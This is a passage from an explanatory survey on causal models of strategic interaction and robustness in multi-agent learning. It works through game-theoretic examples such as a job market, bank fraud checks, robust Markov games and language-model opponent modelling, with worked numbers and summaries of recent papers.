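In the race with a strong smell, the rival's choice affects the first mouse's payoff but not its best decision. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced the concept of strategic relevance to capture this distinction, and *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends it. One agent's policy is strategically relevant to another's if changing the first policy alone can make the second agent's best policy no longer best.

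Koller and Milch's test for relevance uses only the arrows in the diagram. It adds a dial to the other agent's decision that selects that agent's policy. The test then checks whether the dial's setting could tell an observer anything more about the payoffs that the first agent's action can still influence, if the observer already knows that action and everything the first agent knew when it acted. If the arrows rule this out, the first agent can choose its policy without knowing the other's. If they don't, the other's policy may be relevant, depending on the probabilities and payoffs. The race has the same diagram whether the smell is strong or faint, so the test gives the same result in both cases.

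Seeing the other agent's move doesn't remove the need to know its policy, and can even create that need. Suppose two mice each have their own piece of cheese, and both pieces are at the end of the same tunnel, which is equally likely to be the left or the right one. If the mice move at the same time, neither needs to know the other's policy. Now suppose the second mouse sees the first go left before it chooses. The second mouse's nose, which is correct 70% of the time, indicates the right-hand tunnel. The first mouse's nose is correct 80% of the time.

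| First mouse's policy | Chance that the cheese is on the left |
|---|---|
| Follows its nose | 63% |
| Wanders at random | 30% |
| Goes the opposite way to mislead | 10% |

A rival's move can be evidence for the left tunnel, evidence against it, or no evidence either way, depending on why the rival made it. Rajcic and Søgaard make this point about the race, where a mouse that sees its rival move away from the smell has to decide whether the rival is bluffing or just has a poor nose.

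### Arrows between policies

An ordinary influence diagram shows how actions affect each other but not how agents arrive at their policies. Hammond and colleagues add this in a "mechanised game", which gives every decision an extra node for the policy behind it and every chance event an extra node for its table of probabilities. Arrows can then run from any of these extra nodes to an agent's policy. For instance, if the café's choice of policy affects the baker's, an arrow runs from the café's policy to the baker's, in addition to any arrow from a payment to the next delivery.

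Ordinary causal models assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. A new boiler changes how warm a house gets, but not how the weather works. Games break this assumption because agents choose their policies based on the other mechanisms, so changing one mechanism can change the policies too. Policies can also depend on each other in a loop, with each a best response to the other. A loop may have several solutions, one for each equilibrium, so a question about the effect of an intervention can have several correct answers.

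Hammond and colleagues use the diagram to distinguish two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention changes something after the agents have settled on their policies, so they don't adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention changes something while the agents can still take it into account in choosing their policies. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose, not on the order of events in the game.

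Their main example is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and can go to university before applying to a firm. The firm sees only whether the worker has a degree. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

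This game has three kinds of equilibrium, worth 5, 4 and 3.5 to the worker on average. In the best one for the worker, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. Since the firm never sees a graduate, it can have any policy towards graduates, including rejecting them all. In the worst one, everybody goes to university because the firm would probably reject anyone who didn't.

Hammond and colleagues ask what happens if someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, or if a publicly known lottery sends half of all workers. We can use the same payoffs to work out what happens under a public requirement or a secret lottery.

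| Intervention | Worker's average payoff if the firm doesn't know | Worker's average payoff if the firm knows and adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Every worker goes to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of them | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, the result depends on which equilibrium it was in and how it happened to treat the workers it rarely or never saw. If it does know, it can no longer learn anything about a worker from their degree. On average, it gains 0.5 by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires everyone. The worker then gets 5 minus half the average cost of university, or 4.25.

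*Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024) gives a supply chain as another example. How much a breakdown at one company disrupts the whole chain depends on which other companies know about it and how the others adapt.

### A test for when a causal model is needed

Pre-policy and post-policy interventions correspond to the two calculations for the café's switch from late to prompt payment. If the agent switches from π to π′ and the other agent responds by switching from g to R(π′), the total effect on the agent's payoff V is

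V(π′, R(π′)) − V(π, g) = [V(π′, g) − V(π, g)] + [V(π′, R(π′)) − V(π′, g)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, with the other agent's policy held fixed, and the second is the effect of that agent's reaction. For the café, the direct effect is −1 and the reaction adds 2.

If no chain of arrows leads from the agent's policy to the other agent's, then R(π′) = g and the second bracket is zero. The agent needs only a model of g, which it can fit to observations. If there is such a chain, even a perfect model of g gives only the first bracket. The agent then also needs the response function, or a bound that holds for every possible response, such as the minimax guarantee. It may have a narrower bound if the other agent's policy can change only a little. For example, suppose a café that pays promptly gets 1 for ordinary bread and 3 for fresh. If it knows that the baker will change at most a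 tenth of the deliveries, its average payoff from paying promptly will be between 1 and 1.2, so it should go on paying late.

A causal arrow runs from one agent's policy to another's only if three conditions hold. The other agent has to find out about the new policy, whether from an announcement, from watching or from training against it. The new policy has to change what is best for the other agent, or what that agent believes is best. The other agent also has to be able to adapt while the change still matters.

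An agent can react to another agent's moves without there being a causal arrow between their policies. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to every move, but its policy is always "copy the last move". An agent that knows this policy in full can predict the result of any change in its own play without a response function. But a record of constant cooperation doesn't show how the other player responds to defection, so the agent may need data from situations that its usual behaviour never produces, even when there is no arrow.

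| Setting | Does the other's policy respond to the agent's? | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | Not if the partner is a finished program or both follow an agreed convention, but often if the partner is still learning | The partner's policy, or how the partner adapts |
| Opportunistic | Yes, if the other knows the agent's policy and its gains depend on it | The response function, which the agent can work out from the other's gains |
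| Competitive | Only if the agent's policy changes the rival's best choice | The rival's payoffs and options, or nothing if one choice is best against everything the rival can do |
| Adversarial | Yes, if the adversary knows the policy | In a zero-sum game, only the agent's own payoffs, which give the minimax policy |
| Mixed-motive | Not if the other follows a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, but yes if it learns or renegotiates | The whole rule, or how the other learns |

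Goal alignment mostly determines how the other agent's response affects the agent's payoff, and whether a worst-case bound is a good substitute for the response function. It doesn't determine whether the agent's choices influence the other agent. Minimax gives up no payoff against an adversary in a zero-sum game, but the inspector who used it against the contractor would lose 0.5 instead of about 0.25.

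Influence can also run in only one direction. The programs that learned to beat a fixed copy of KataGo needed to model only its current policy. KataGo's developers were defending a program that influenced how the attackers played, so they could learn little about the next attack from a record of past ones.

The causal diagram is slightly different when the agents are copies of one program. Neither copy's policy responds to the other's, but both come from the same code. A developer who changes that code changes both policies, so a forecast of the change's effects will be wrong if it holds the second copy's policy fixed.

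### Must a capable agent have learned a causal model?

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) suggests that any sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned the causes at work in its environment. The agent in question knows how its environment has changed and must choose well without further practice. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so choosing well requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

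Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally after every change in a large class, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the full causal network behind its payoff. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition, which is that to protect its payoff from disturbances, the agent must know what directly affects the payoff, then what affects those causes, and so on.

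The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an inspector earns 1 for checking the site with the fault, and that the fault is at site A with probability 0.7 in mild weather. An observer doesn't know this probability but can see which site the inspector would check under any circumstances. The observer asks which site the inspector would check if, with probability q, the fault were left where mild weather put it and, with probability 1 − q, someone moved it to site B. Checking A then earns 0.7q on average, and checking B earns 1 − 0.7q. The inspector switches sites at q = 5/7, so the observer can calculate the hidden probability as 1/(2q) = 0.7.

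If the same procedure gives 0.1 for frosty weather, the observer has also learned, without seeing any faults, that frost affects where the fault appears.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must cope with every local intervention on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe, and with every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it or adding 1.
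- No single policy may be best in every environment, since an agent with such a policy would have no need to know anything.
- The task must be unmediated, which means that the agent's decision can't affect its payoff by changing the environment. Predicting the weather is unmediated, and watering a garden isn't.
- The result holds for almost all environments. In rare cases a cause changes only how widely the payoff varies and not its average, so the agent's choices don't reveal it.

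A second version of the theorem covers agents that fall slightly short of the optimum. The observer can then reconstruct an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. When the shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. A third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find approximately optimal policies.

The theorem shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its policies contain the same information as one. It does not show that the agent stores a diagram or reasons with one. The theorem also requires the agent to cope with a very demanding class of changes, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned less of the network.

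The theorem has little bearing on strategic interaction, because an agent whose policy influences others, and through them its own payoff, is in a mediated task. Richens and Everitt also observe that many causal discovery methods assume independent mechanisms, which amounts to assuming that no agents help generate the data.

### Does the theorem extend to other agents?

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the condition that the task be unmediated. It also identifies conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the other agents in the same environment.

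The workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, describes the method in detail. In one example, a program controls a sprinkler and observes the month, which affects the chance of rain. It gets a reward for wet grass but a penalty each time it uses the sprinkler. An algorithm checks what the program would do under many different interventions, finds the points at which its choice changes, and works backwards from the payoff to the causes of each variable. The method needs the program's exact optimal policies, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

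When there are two agents, Ceriscioli and Mohan apply the method to one and treat the other's decision as a chance event. They either assign the second agent a policy or assume it has a fixed but unknown one. Both agents share a payoff in their example, and the assumption is harmless for a team whose designer sets every policy.

A strategic agent would violate the assumption that its policy stays fixed. Suppose the firm in the job market currently hires people without degrees and rejects graduates, as it may in the equilibrium where nobody goes to university. Even if a model is right about the costs of university, the value of a job and the share of lazy workers, it will predict that a public lottery leaves the worker with 1.75 on average if it treats the firm's policy as fixed. Once the firm responds, the worker gets 4.25.

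One could try to repair the model by treating the agent's whole policy as the decision and the other agent's policy as one of its effects. But the method in the workshop version requires as input the probabilities of everything the decision directly affects. These would include the response function, so the observer would have to supply what the agent most needs to learn.

The second step, working out the best policies for the other agents, has a similar difficulty. The firm's best response is easy to compute from the causal model and the worker's policy. But if the worker then responds to the firm, the calculation may settle in any of several equilibria, and the causal model of the environment isn't enough to determine which.

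### Separating physics from other agents' policies

In a Markov game, the agents act at each step, and their joint actions and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. A causal Markov game also specifies what causes what within each step and from one step to the next. Fox applies mechanised diagrams to Markov games. In these diagrams, the effect of a late payment on next month's bread is an arrow between events at different steps, while the baker's decision to adopt a new policy towards late payers involves an arrow between policies.

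Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, study how a program can learn the physics of such a game by watching other agents play it. They describe the game with three equations:

- next state = f(state, all agents' actions, noise)
- reward = r(state, all agents' actions, noise)
- each agent's action = policy(state, that agent's hidden intent)

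The hidden intents cause trouble because they make the agents' actions correlated. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, although the real reason to go is the green light.

To predict the effect of one agent's action, they use the formula

P(next state | do(aᵢ), H) = Σ P(next state | aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, H) · P(a₋ᵢ | H)

Here aᵢ is the agent's own action, a₋ᵢ is the others' actions, and H is the history. The sum runs over every combination of actions the others might take. The first factor is physics, which stays the same whoever is playing, and the second is the others' policy.

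Suppose two robots meet in a corridor wide enough for only one. In the demonstrations, they follow a shared plan. Half the time the first robot goes and the second waits, and half the time they do the reverse. The first robot got through every time it went, so a purely statistical model predicts that going will succeed with probability 1. If the first robot now ignores the plan and always goes, the second will wait only half the time, so the probability of success is 1 · 0.5 + 0 · 0.5 = 0.5.

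To fill in the 0, the program must know what happens when both robots go, which the demonstrations never show. Ghosh and colleagues therefore have each demonstrator act at random some of the time:

new policy = (1 − σ) · expert policy + σ · random policy

If σ is 0.2 and the random policy chooses equally between going and waiting, the robot that should go does so 90% of the time, and the one that should wait goes 10% of the time. Both therefore go in about 90 of every 1,000 demonstrations. According to the researchers' error bound, the number of demonstrations needed for n agents grows as 1/σⁿ. Increasing the number of agents from two to four multiplies the demonstrations needed by 4 if σ is 0.5, and by 100 if σ is 0.1.

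#### Varied behaviour mattered more than the graph

Ghosh and colleagues trained 1,240 models on three coordination tasks, in which agents had to open two doors in order, reach their goals without colliding, or pass each other in a narrow corridor. Most of the models received a causal graph that indicated how much weight to give each input. An algorithm had estimated this graph from the same demonstrations used to train the models. One type of model received no graph.

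Models with more accurate graphs made better predictions when the agents' policies changed, but only because more random behaviour in the demonstrations (a higher σ) improved both the graphs and the predictions. When Ghosh and colleagues compared models with the same σ, graph accuracy was no longer related to prediction accuracy. A model without a graph did as well as one with a graph, provided that both could observe the full state.

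Raising σ reduced prediction error under adversarial policies by up to two orders of magnitude, while adding demonstrations at the same σ made little difference. But very high values of σ made the models transfer less well to altered environments.

The graph did help when agents could see only part of the state, or when the layout of the environment changed. An incorrect graph was worse than no graph. The results also depended on how many past steps the models included. In a version of the door task where a door opened three steps after an agent used the switch, the algorithm never found the link if it used fewer than three past steps. With three or more, it recovered about 60% of the true mechanisms.

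These results are about physics, so the user has to supply the second factor in the formula, the others' policy, when making a prediction. If the others respond to the agent's new policy, the user needs the policy they adopt in response, which the demonstrations don't contain. Random behaviour by the agent can't fully solve this problem either, because opponents who notice it will respond to the randomness rather than to the policy the agent adopts later.

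### Do causal diagrams help language models predict opponents?

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model predicts opponents better if it first draws a diagram of how they decide. The diagram begins with an arrow from everything the model can observe to the opponent's action. After each of the opponent's moves, the model writes down what reasoning might have led to it, extracts intermediate steps, such as a belief about what the others will do, and adds them to the diagram. It keeps the steps that recur most often and drops the rest.

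To predict the next move, the model goes through the diagram and looks up similar past cases at each step. It saves a case only if that case led to a correct prediction.

Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o, which many newer models now outperform. In one game, each player picks a number from 1 to 100 and tries to be closest to 80% of the average. SOM won 53% of the time on average across seven kinds of opponent, compared with 45% for the next best method, which reasons about what the others expect. In an auction where players bid for the water they need to survive, SOM lasted an average of 7.8 rounds, compared with 7.1 for the same method. SOM also did better than the other methods in a word game with hidden roles.

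The researchers then added the parts of SOM one by one in the number game. The opponent was GPT-4o, instructed to reason step by step.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With arrows from observations straight to the action | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rare steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples from past successes (full SOM) | 25.3% | 61% |

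The first diagram accounts for most of the fall in prediction error, although it only links every observation to the action and contains no discovery about the opponent. The improvement may therefore come from making the model go through the evidence in order rather than from finding the real causes. The intermediate steps reduced the error by only 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 32, so prediction error alone is a poor measure of an opponent model's usefulness.

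A finished diagram and its examples also helped weaker models. LLaMA-3-8B won 7% of its games against this opponent when it reasoned step by step, and 31% when it used the diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows show dependencies inferred from observation, which have not been verified as causes of the opponent's decisions. A causal test would change one of the supposed causes, such as what the opponent can see, and check whether the opponent's action changes as the diagram predicts.

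Even a correct diagram of this kind would describe only the opponent's current policy and would omit how that policy responds to SOM's. SOM kept its diagram fixed during evaluation. It did worst in both the number game and the auction against opponents that also used SOM. Against these opponents in the auction, it lasted only 4.9 rounds, while three of the five other methods lasted between 5.5 and 6.1.

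## How does robustness to other agents differ from robustness to noise?

An agent that can't find out how others will respond may still be able to choose a robust policy, one that works tolerably well even if conditions are worse than expected. Many methods for finding such policies deal with uncertainty about the environment, such as whether a road will be icier than usual. Strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what other agents will choose and how they will react, requires different methods because those agents can respond to the robust policy itself.

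### The worst case over a set of environments

A Markov decision process describes the problem of a single agent. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and these two things determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent doesn't know these probabilities exactly. It knows only that they belong to an uncertainty set 𝒫, and it looks for the policy π that achieves

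max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

where R(π, P) is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that we can picture as two doors. One leads to a room worth 1 and the other to a room worth 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. After each visit to a room, it returns to the doors. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, always choosing the right door is worth 4.74. Tossing a coin every time is worth 2.37, whichever door leads to the room worth 1. The agent can do better by tossing a coin only for its first choice. If that door leads to the room worth 1, the agent keeps using it, and otherwise it switches to the other door permanently.

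Learning works here because the rooms stay where they are. Suppose instead that an opponent knows the agent's policy and can swap the rooms before each visit.

| Policy | Rooms stay in place | Opponent can swap the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin every time | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Toss a coin once, then learn | 4.29 | 0.45 |

The opponent can't predict a coin toss, but it can predict every choice the second policy makes after its first. Against an opponent that reacts, the second policy therefore earns less than a fifth of what coin-tossing earns, even though it is the better policy when the environment is unknown but fixed.

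*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) also relies on the unknown change staying fixed. In its example, a delivery rover moves from a temperate city to a place with different friction or visibility. The rover starts with a list of possible changes and updates the probability of each as it drives. Friction doesn't depend on the rover's plans, so what it learns on one trip remains useful on the next.

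### When the shift is aimed

A robust Markov decision process assumes that the uncertainty set is the same for every policy. Suppose a bank's records show 200 thefts a month through large transfers and 10 through small ones. Each day the bank can check either all the large transfers or all the small ones, and checking a transfer stops any theft through it. To allow for noise, the bank assumes that either number could double. Checking the large transfers every day would then miss at most 20 thefts a month, while checking the small ones could miss up to 400, so the bank checks the large ones.

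But thieves can split a large transfer into several small ones. Once they learn of the policy, they use small transfers for all 210 thefts, and the bank misses more than ten times as many as in its supposed worst case. The records showed no sign of this because thieves had no reason to split transfers while nobody was checking them. Noise might have affected either kind of transfer, but thieves switch to whichever kind the bank doesn't check.

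A wider set of the same shape wouldn't help, because it would still treat the two numbers as unrelated. If either number could be 21 times as high, checking the large transfers could miss 210 thefts and checking the small ones could miss 4,200, so the bank would still check only the large ones. If the bank instead assumes that there are 210 thefts in total and that thieves can divide them in any way, its best policy is to toss a coin each day to decide which transfers to check. It then misses 105 thefts a month on average, whatever the thieves do.

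Rectangular sets treat each state's probabilities as unrelated. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) criticises them as too cautious when the probabilities depend on common factors, but they are popular because they make the problem tractable. Grand-Clément shows that for a general set, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

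A fixed set can therefore protect an agent against others who react, but only if the set includes every reaction available to them. To build such a set, the bank had to know what thieves are able to do, because its records were not enough.

### Robust Markov games

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exogenous uncertainty, which doesn't depend on the agents' decisions, from endogenous uncertainty, which arises from them. A model can include several agents and still leave out the second kind. In a robust Markov game, several agents share an environment, and each maximises its own worst-case return over a set of transition probabilities. But according to *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024), earlier work on robust multi-agent learning covered only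 uncertainty about the environment, not about opponents' strategies.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) moves part of the way towards strategic uncertainty by letting the uncertainty set depend on the other agents' policies. Suppose a task succeeds exactly when a partner helps, and the partner helps half the time. The agent allows for an error of 0.3 in the probability of success. The older approach applies this error separately to each of the partner's actions. Success after help falls from 1 to 0.7, but success without help can't fall below 0, so the worst case is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Shi and colleagues first average over the partner's actions and then subtract the error, which gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Their version covers the possibility that the partner helps less often than expected.

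It also needs less data when there are many agents. For the older sets, the known bounds on the data needed grow with the number of joint actions, which is almost 10 million for ten agents with five actions each. The new bound grows with the sum of the agents' actions, which is 50 in the same case. However, halving the permitted error multiplies the new bound by 16 and the best older bound by 4. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) studies the same kind of set in games with very many states, assuming the games have a linear structure.

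### Equilibria that allow for deviations

Lanzetti and colleagues put the uncertainty directly on the other agents' policies. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each agent's policy maximises

min over σ within ε of the others' policies of U(own policy, σ)

where U is the agent's expected payoff and ε limits how much probability the others might shift between actions. With ε = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium, and when ε is large enough to allow any behaviour, each agent plays its minimax policy. In a two-player zero-sum game the choice of ε makes no difference, because equilibrium and minimax policies coincide.

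One of their examples is a game between a worker and a manager. The worker's payoff comes first.

| | Manager inspects | Manager doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker shirks** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Worker works** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the ordinary equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the manager inspects half the time. A cautious worker fears that inspections may be ε more frequent than expected, so shirking is attractive only if the expected frequency of inspections is at most 0.5 − ε. A cautious manager skips inspections only if the expected frequency of shirking is at most 0.5 − ε. The equilibria for several values of ε are as follows.

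| ε | Worker shirks | Manager inspects | Worker's payoff | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 40% | 5.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 5.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

Moderate caution benefits both players. Lanzetti and colleagues also found this effect in a traffic network and a game about contributing to a public good. But at ε = 0.6, the manager inspects a worker who never shirks, and the manager's payoff falls from 5 to 0.

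The main example is a self-driving car approaching a parent and child who want to cross the road. In one ordinary equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but a disastrous collision follows if the family crosses anyway. In another, the car stops and the family crosses. If both sides play their minimax policies, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. For ε from 0.11 to 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for the car to slow down and the family to wait. Slowing down is only slightly worse for the car than keeping speed when families wait, and it is better on average once 3% of them cross.

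These equilibria protect an agent against others who stray from the expected policies. But they leave out how the others would respond if the agent changed its policy, because each agent still takes the centre of its set as given. A thief who responds by moving every theft to another kind of transfer is far outside a set with a small ε.

#### Risk aversion and imperfect choices

Mazumdar and colleagues combine caution about others with imperfect choices. In their risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but not always. They also dislike the risk that other players' choices create. One version evaluates a policy x, given the others' policy y, as

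min over p of U(x, p) + (1/τ) · D(p ‖ y)

Here an imaginary adversary replaces y with a worse policy p but incurs a penalty for departing from y. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which piKL also uses. A higher τ makes the penalty smaller and the player more cautious. If a partner provides help worth 1 on 90% of occasions, a player who ignores risk values the help at 0.9, while a player with τ = 1 values it at 0.84 and one with τ = 5 at 0.45.

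The choice of penalty matters when past data are the only guide. If the partner has always helped so far and the agent takes this record as y, the divergence is infinite for any p that includes an action with zero probability under y. The help is then worth 1 for every τ, and the method gives no protection against behaviour that has never occurred. For that reason, Lanzetti and colleagues instead use a measure based on how much probability has to move and how far, which also allows for unused actions.

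Mazumdar and colleagues' equilibrium is attractive mainly because it is easy to compute. Finding an ordinary equilibrium is generally intractable even with two players, but finding theirs takes polynomial time when the players' risk aversion and tendency to make mistakes fall within a certain range, which is the same for every payoff table. That range includes values that reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. The researchers fitted these values to each game after seeing how people had played it, which weakens the evidence.

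### Adversarial training

Instead of describing a set of policies, a designer can train an opponent to find the agent's weaknesses and then train the agent against it, as researchers did with KataGo. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains why this fails in cooperative games. Suppose one of the two drivers on the narrow road has a third option, ramming the other car, which makes both drivers lose 1. An adversary that wants the other driver to do badly will always ram. The other driver learns nothing from this, because neither side of the road is safer than the other.

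Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner policy. Ramming is never a best response, but driving on the right is one when the partner also drives on the right. The adversary will now choose the right against a driver who always keeps left. The driver learns to choose between the two sides at random, which guarantees safe passage half the time with any partner that meets the requirement.

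A third program, the manipulator, enforces the requirement. The adversary learns only to earn as much as it can with the manipulator as its partner. The manipulator uses opponent shaping, adjusting its own play so that what the adversary learns will work against the agent under test.

The test was a game in which two players, who cannot see each other's position, collect coins and score if they choose the same colour. Each row of the table shows an agent's average reward. The regret attack searches for partners with whom the agent does badly but another agent does well.

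| Training method | At the end of training | Rational attack | Regret attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with rational partners | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Regret-based training with rational partners | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 |

The self-play agent looks robust under one attack and fragile under the other, so surviving a single attack is weak evidence of robustness. Regret-based training lowered reward during training by only 0.05 and raised the lowest score under the two rational attacks from 0.16 to 0.84. No agent can counter the unrestricted attacker, which refuses to collect coins.

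*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) instead restricts the adversary to choosing among partners that a generative model of cooperative play produces. This rules out sabotage, but it also leaves the agent unprepared for partners that the model can't produce.

### Adversarial risk analysis

A defender who knows something about an attacker can do better than prepare for every possible attack. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender estimates how likely each reaction is and picks the policy with the best expected result. Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024) say in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation* that the defender should model the attacker's intent, capability and knowledge, which they add to a causal diagram as hidden variables. An ordinary causal diagram isn't enough, because an attacker who hears about an intervention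 may try to get round it.

For the bank, the attacker's intent is to steal money. Suppose the bank believes there is a 70% chance that thieves are capable of splitting transfers, and an 80% chance that such thieves will know about its policy. The probability that they react is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the bank checks the large transfers every day, it expects to miss

0.56 × 210 + 0.44 × 10 = 122

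thefts a month. Tossing a coin misses 105 whether or not the thieves react, so it is the better policy. If the bank thought that a reaction had a probability below 0.475, it should check the large transfers every day.

Ramiah and colleagues simplify the defender's task by assuming that both sides share the same causal diagram, so the defender has to guess only the attacker's estimates for particular parts of it. They consider only one defender and one attacker, and their example is an enemy who tries to get an agent into a friendly state.

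### What the methods guarantee

| Method | What the agent has to know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Markov decision process | A set that contains the true probabilities | A minimum expected reward, as long as the probabilities stay in the set |
| Robust Markov game with Shi and colleagues' sets | The others' policies and the likely size of the error | An equilibrium exists. With a simulator, agents can learn a weaker kind, in which a shared random signal may coordinate them |
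| Strategically robust equilibrium | The others' equilibrium policies and how far they may stray | An equilibrium exists in every finite game, and each agent has a minimum expected payoff while the others stay within ε |
| Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium | Everyone's payoffs, risk aversion and tendency to make mistakes | Polynomial-time computation in finite games, for a certain range of risk aversion and mistakes |
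| Adversarial training with rational partners | A simulator of the game | None for neural networks, because training may miss the worst partner |
| Adversarial risk analysis | The attacker's intent, capability and knowledge | The best expected result if the defender's beliefs are right, but no minimum |

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) proves that a learning algorithm reaches a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium in two-player games without a fixed end, when the players don't give too much weight to future rewards.

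### The cost of the wrong kind of robustness

Practising with a noisy partner doesn't prepare an agent for one with a different plan. Lauffer and colleagues trained some self-play agents in Overcooked with a stronger incentive to act randomly, which also made their practice partners noisier. In one kitchen layout, these agents worked well with each other but were completely incompatible with agents trained with a weaker incentive. In another layout, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent's strategy depended on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, but the adversary moved anticlockwise. Random slips would rarely make a practice partner move anticlockwise consistently.

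Worst-case caution can be just as harmful with a partner. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) study the Stag Hunt in *The Price of Paranoia*. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for a shared stag, 1 for plants and 0 for hunting alone, a player who cares only about the average payoff should hunt if the partner hunts with probability at least 0.2. If the player instead subtracts β standard deviations from the average, the required probability rises to 0.45 with β = 0.5 and to 0.67 with β = 1. A player with β = 1 will collect plants even if the partner hunts 60% of the time, giving up an average payoff of 3 for a certain 1. Two players who consider only the worst case never hunt, so each gets 1 instead of 5.

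Ganguly and colleagues apply the caution to learning instead. Their agent estimates the probability q that its partner will hunt, and multiplies each update of its own policy by

1 / (1 + β · q(1 − q))

With β = 1, this factor is 0.8 for a partner who hunts half the time and 0.95 for one who hunts 95% of the time. The agent therefore changes its policy more slowly when the partner is hard to predict, and is less likely to give up on hunting after a few accidental failures. In a repeated Stag Hunt with very noisy partners, the agent kept cooperating almost all the time, while ordinary learners stopped. It had trouble when the partner's policy itself changed very quickly.

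But caution about a partner can also lead to more cooperation. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, describe two robots that push an object towards a target. Both incur a loss if their total force differs from 1, and each incurs a further loss for its own effort. The robots act somewhat randomly, and τ again measures their caution. The results below come from their formula and omit a constant loss due to randomness.

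| τ | Average force from each robot | Loss to each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.100 |
| 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.119 |

Without caution, each robot relies too much on the other. Some caution corrects this, but too much makes the robots put in more effort than the extra accuracy justifies. Qu and colleagues prove that the shared part of the reward rises with τ in games of this type, as long as τ stays below a certain limit. They also prove that enough caution reduces free-riding in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions. Quadrupling the players' caution halves the largest difference in effort that their theorem allows.

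The two results differ because the safe action is different. A robot that plans for a slackening partner can compensate by pushing harder. A hunter can't catch the stag alone, so the only protection against an unreliable partner is to stop cooperating. A designer therefore has to know whether an agent's own effort can replace its partner's before deciding how cautious to make the agent.

Qu and colleagues also built a learning algorithm on this principle. Across several cooperative tasks, it worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than a standard method whose agents had learned to free-ride. In their tests, Fictitious Co-Play needed far more computing power and still did poorly. Small experiments with teams of language models were consistent with these results.

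## How many levels of reasoning about others are worth the effort?

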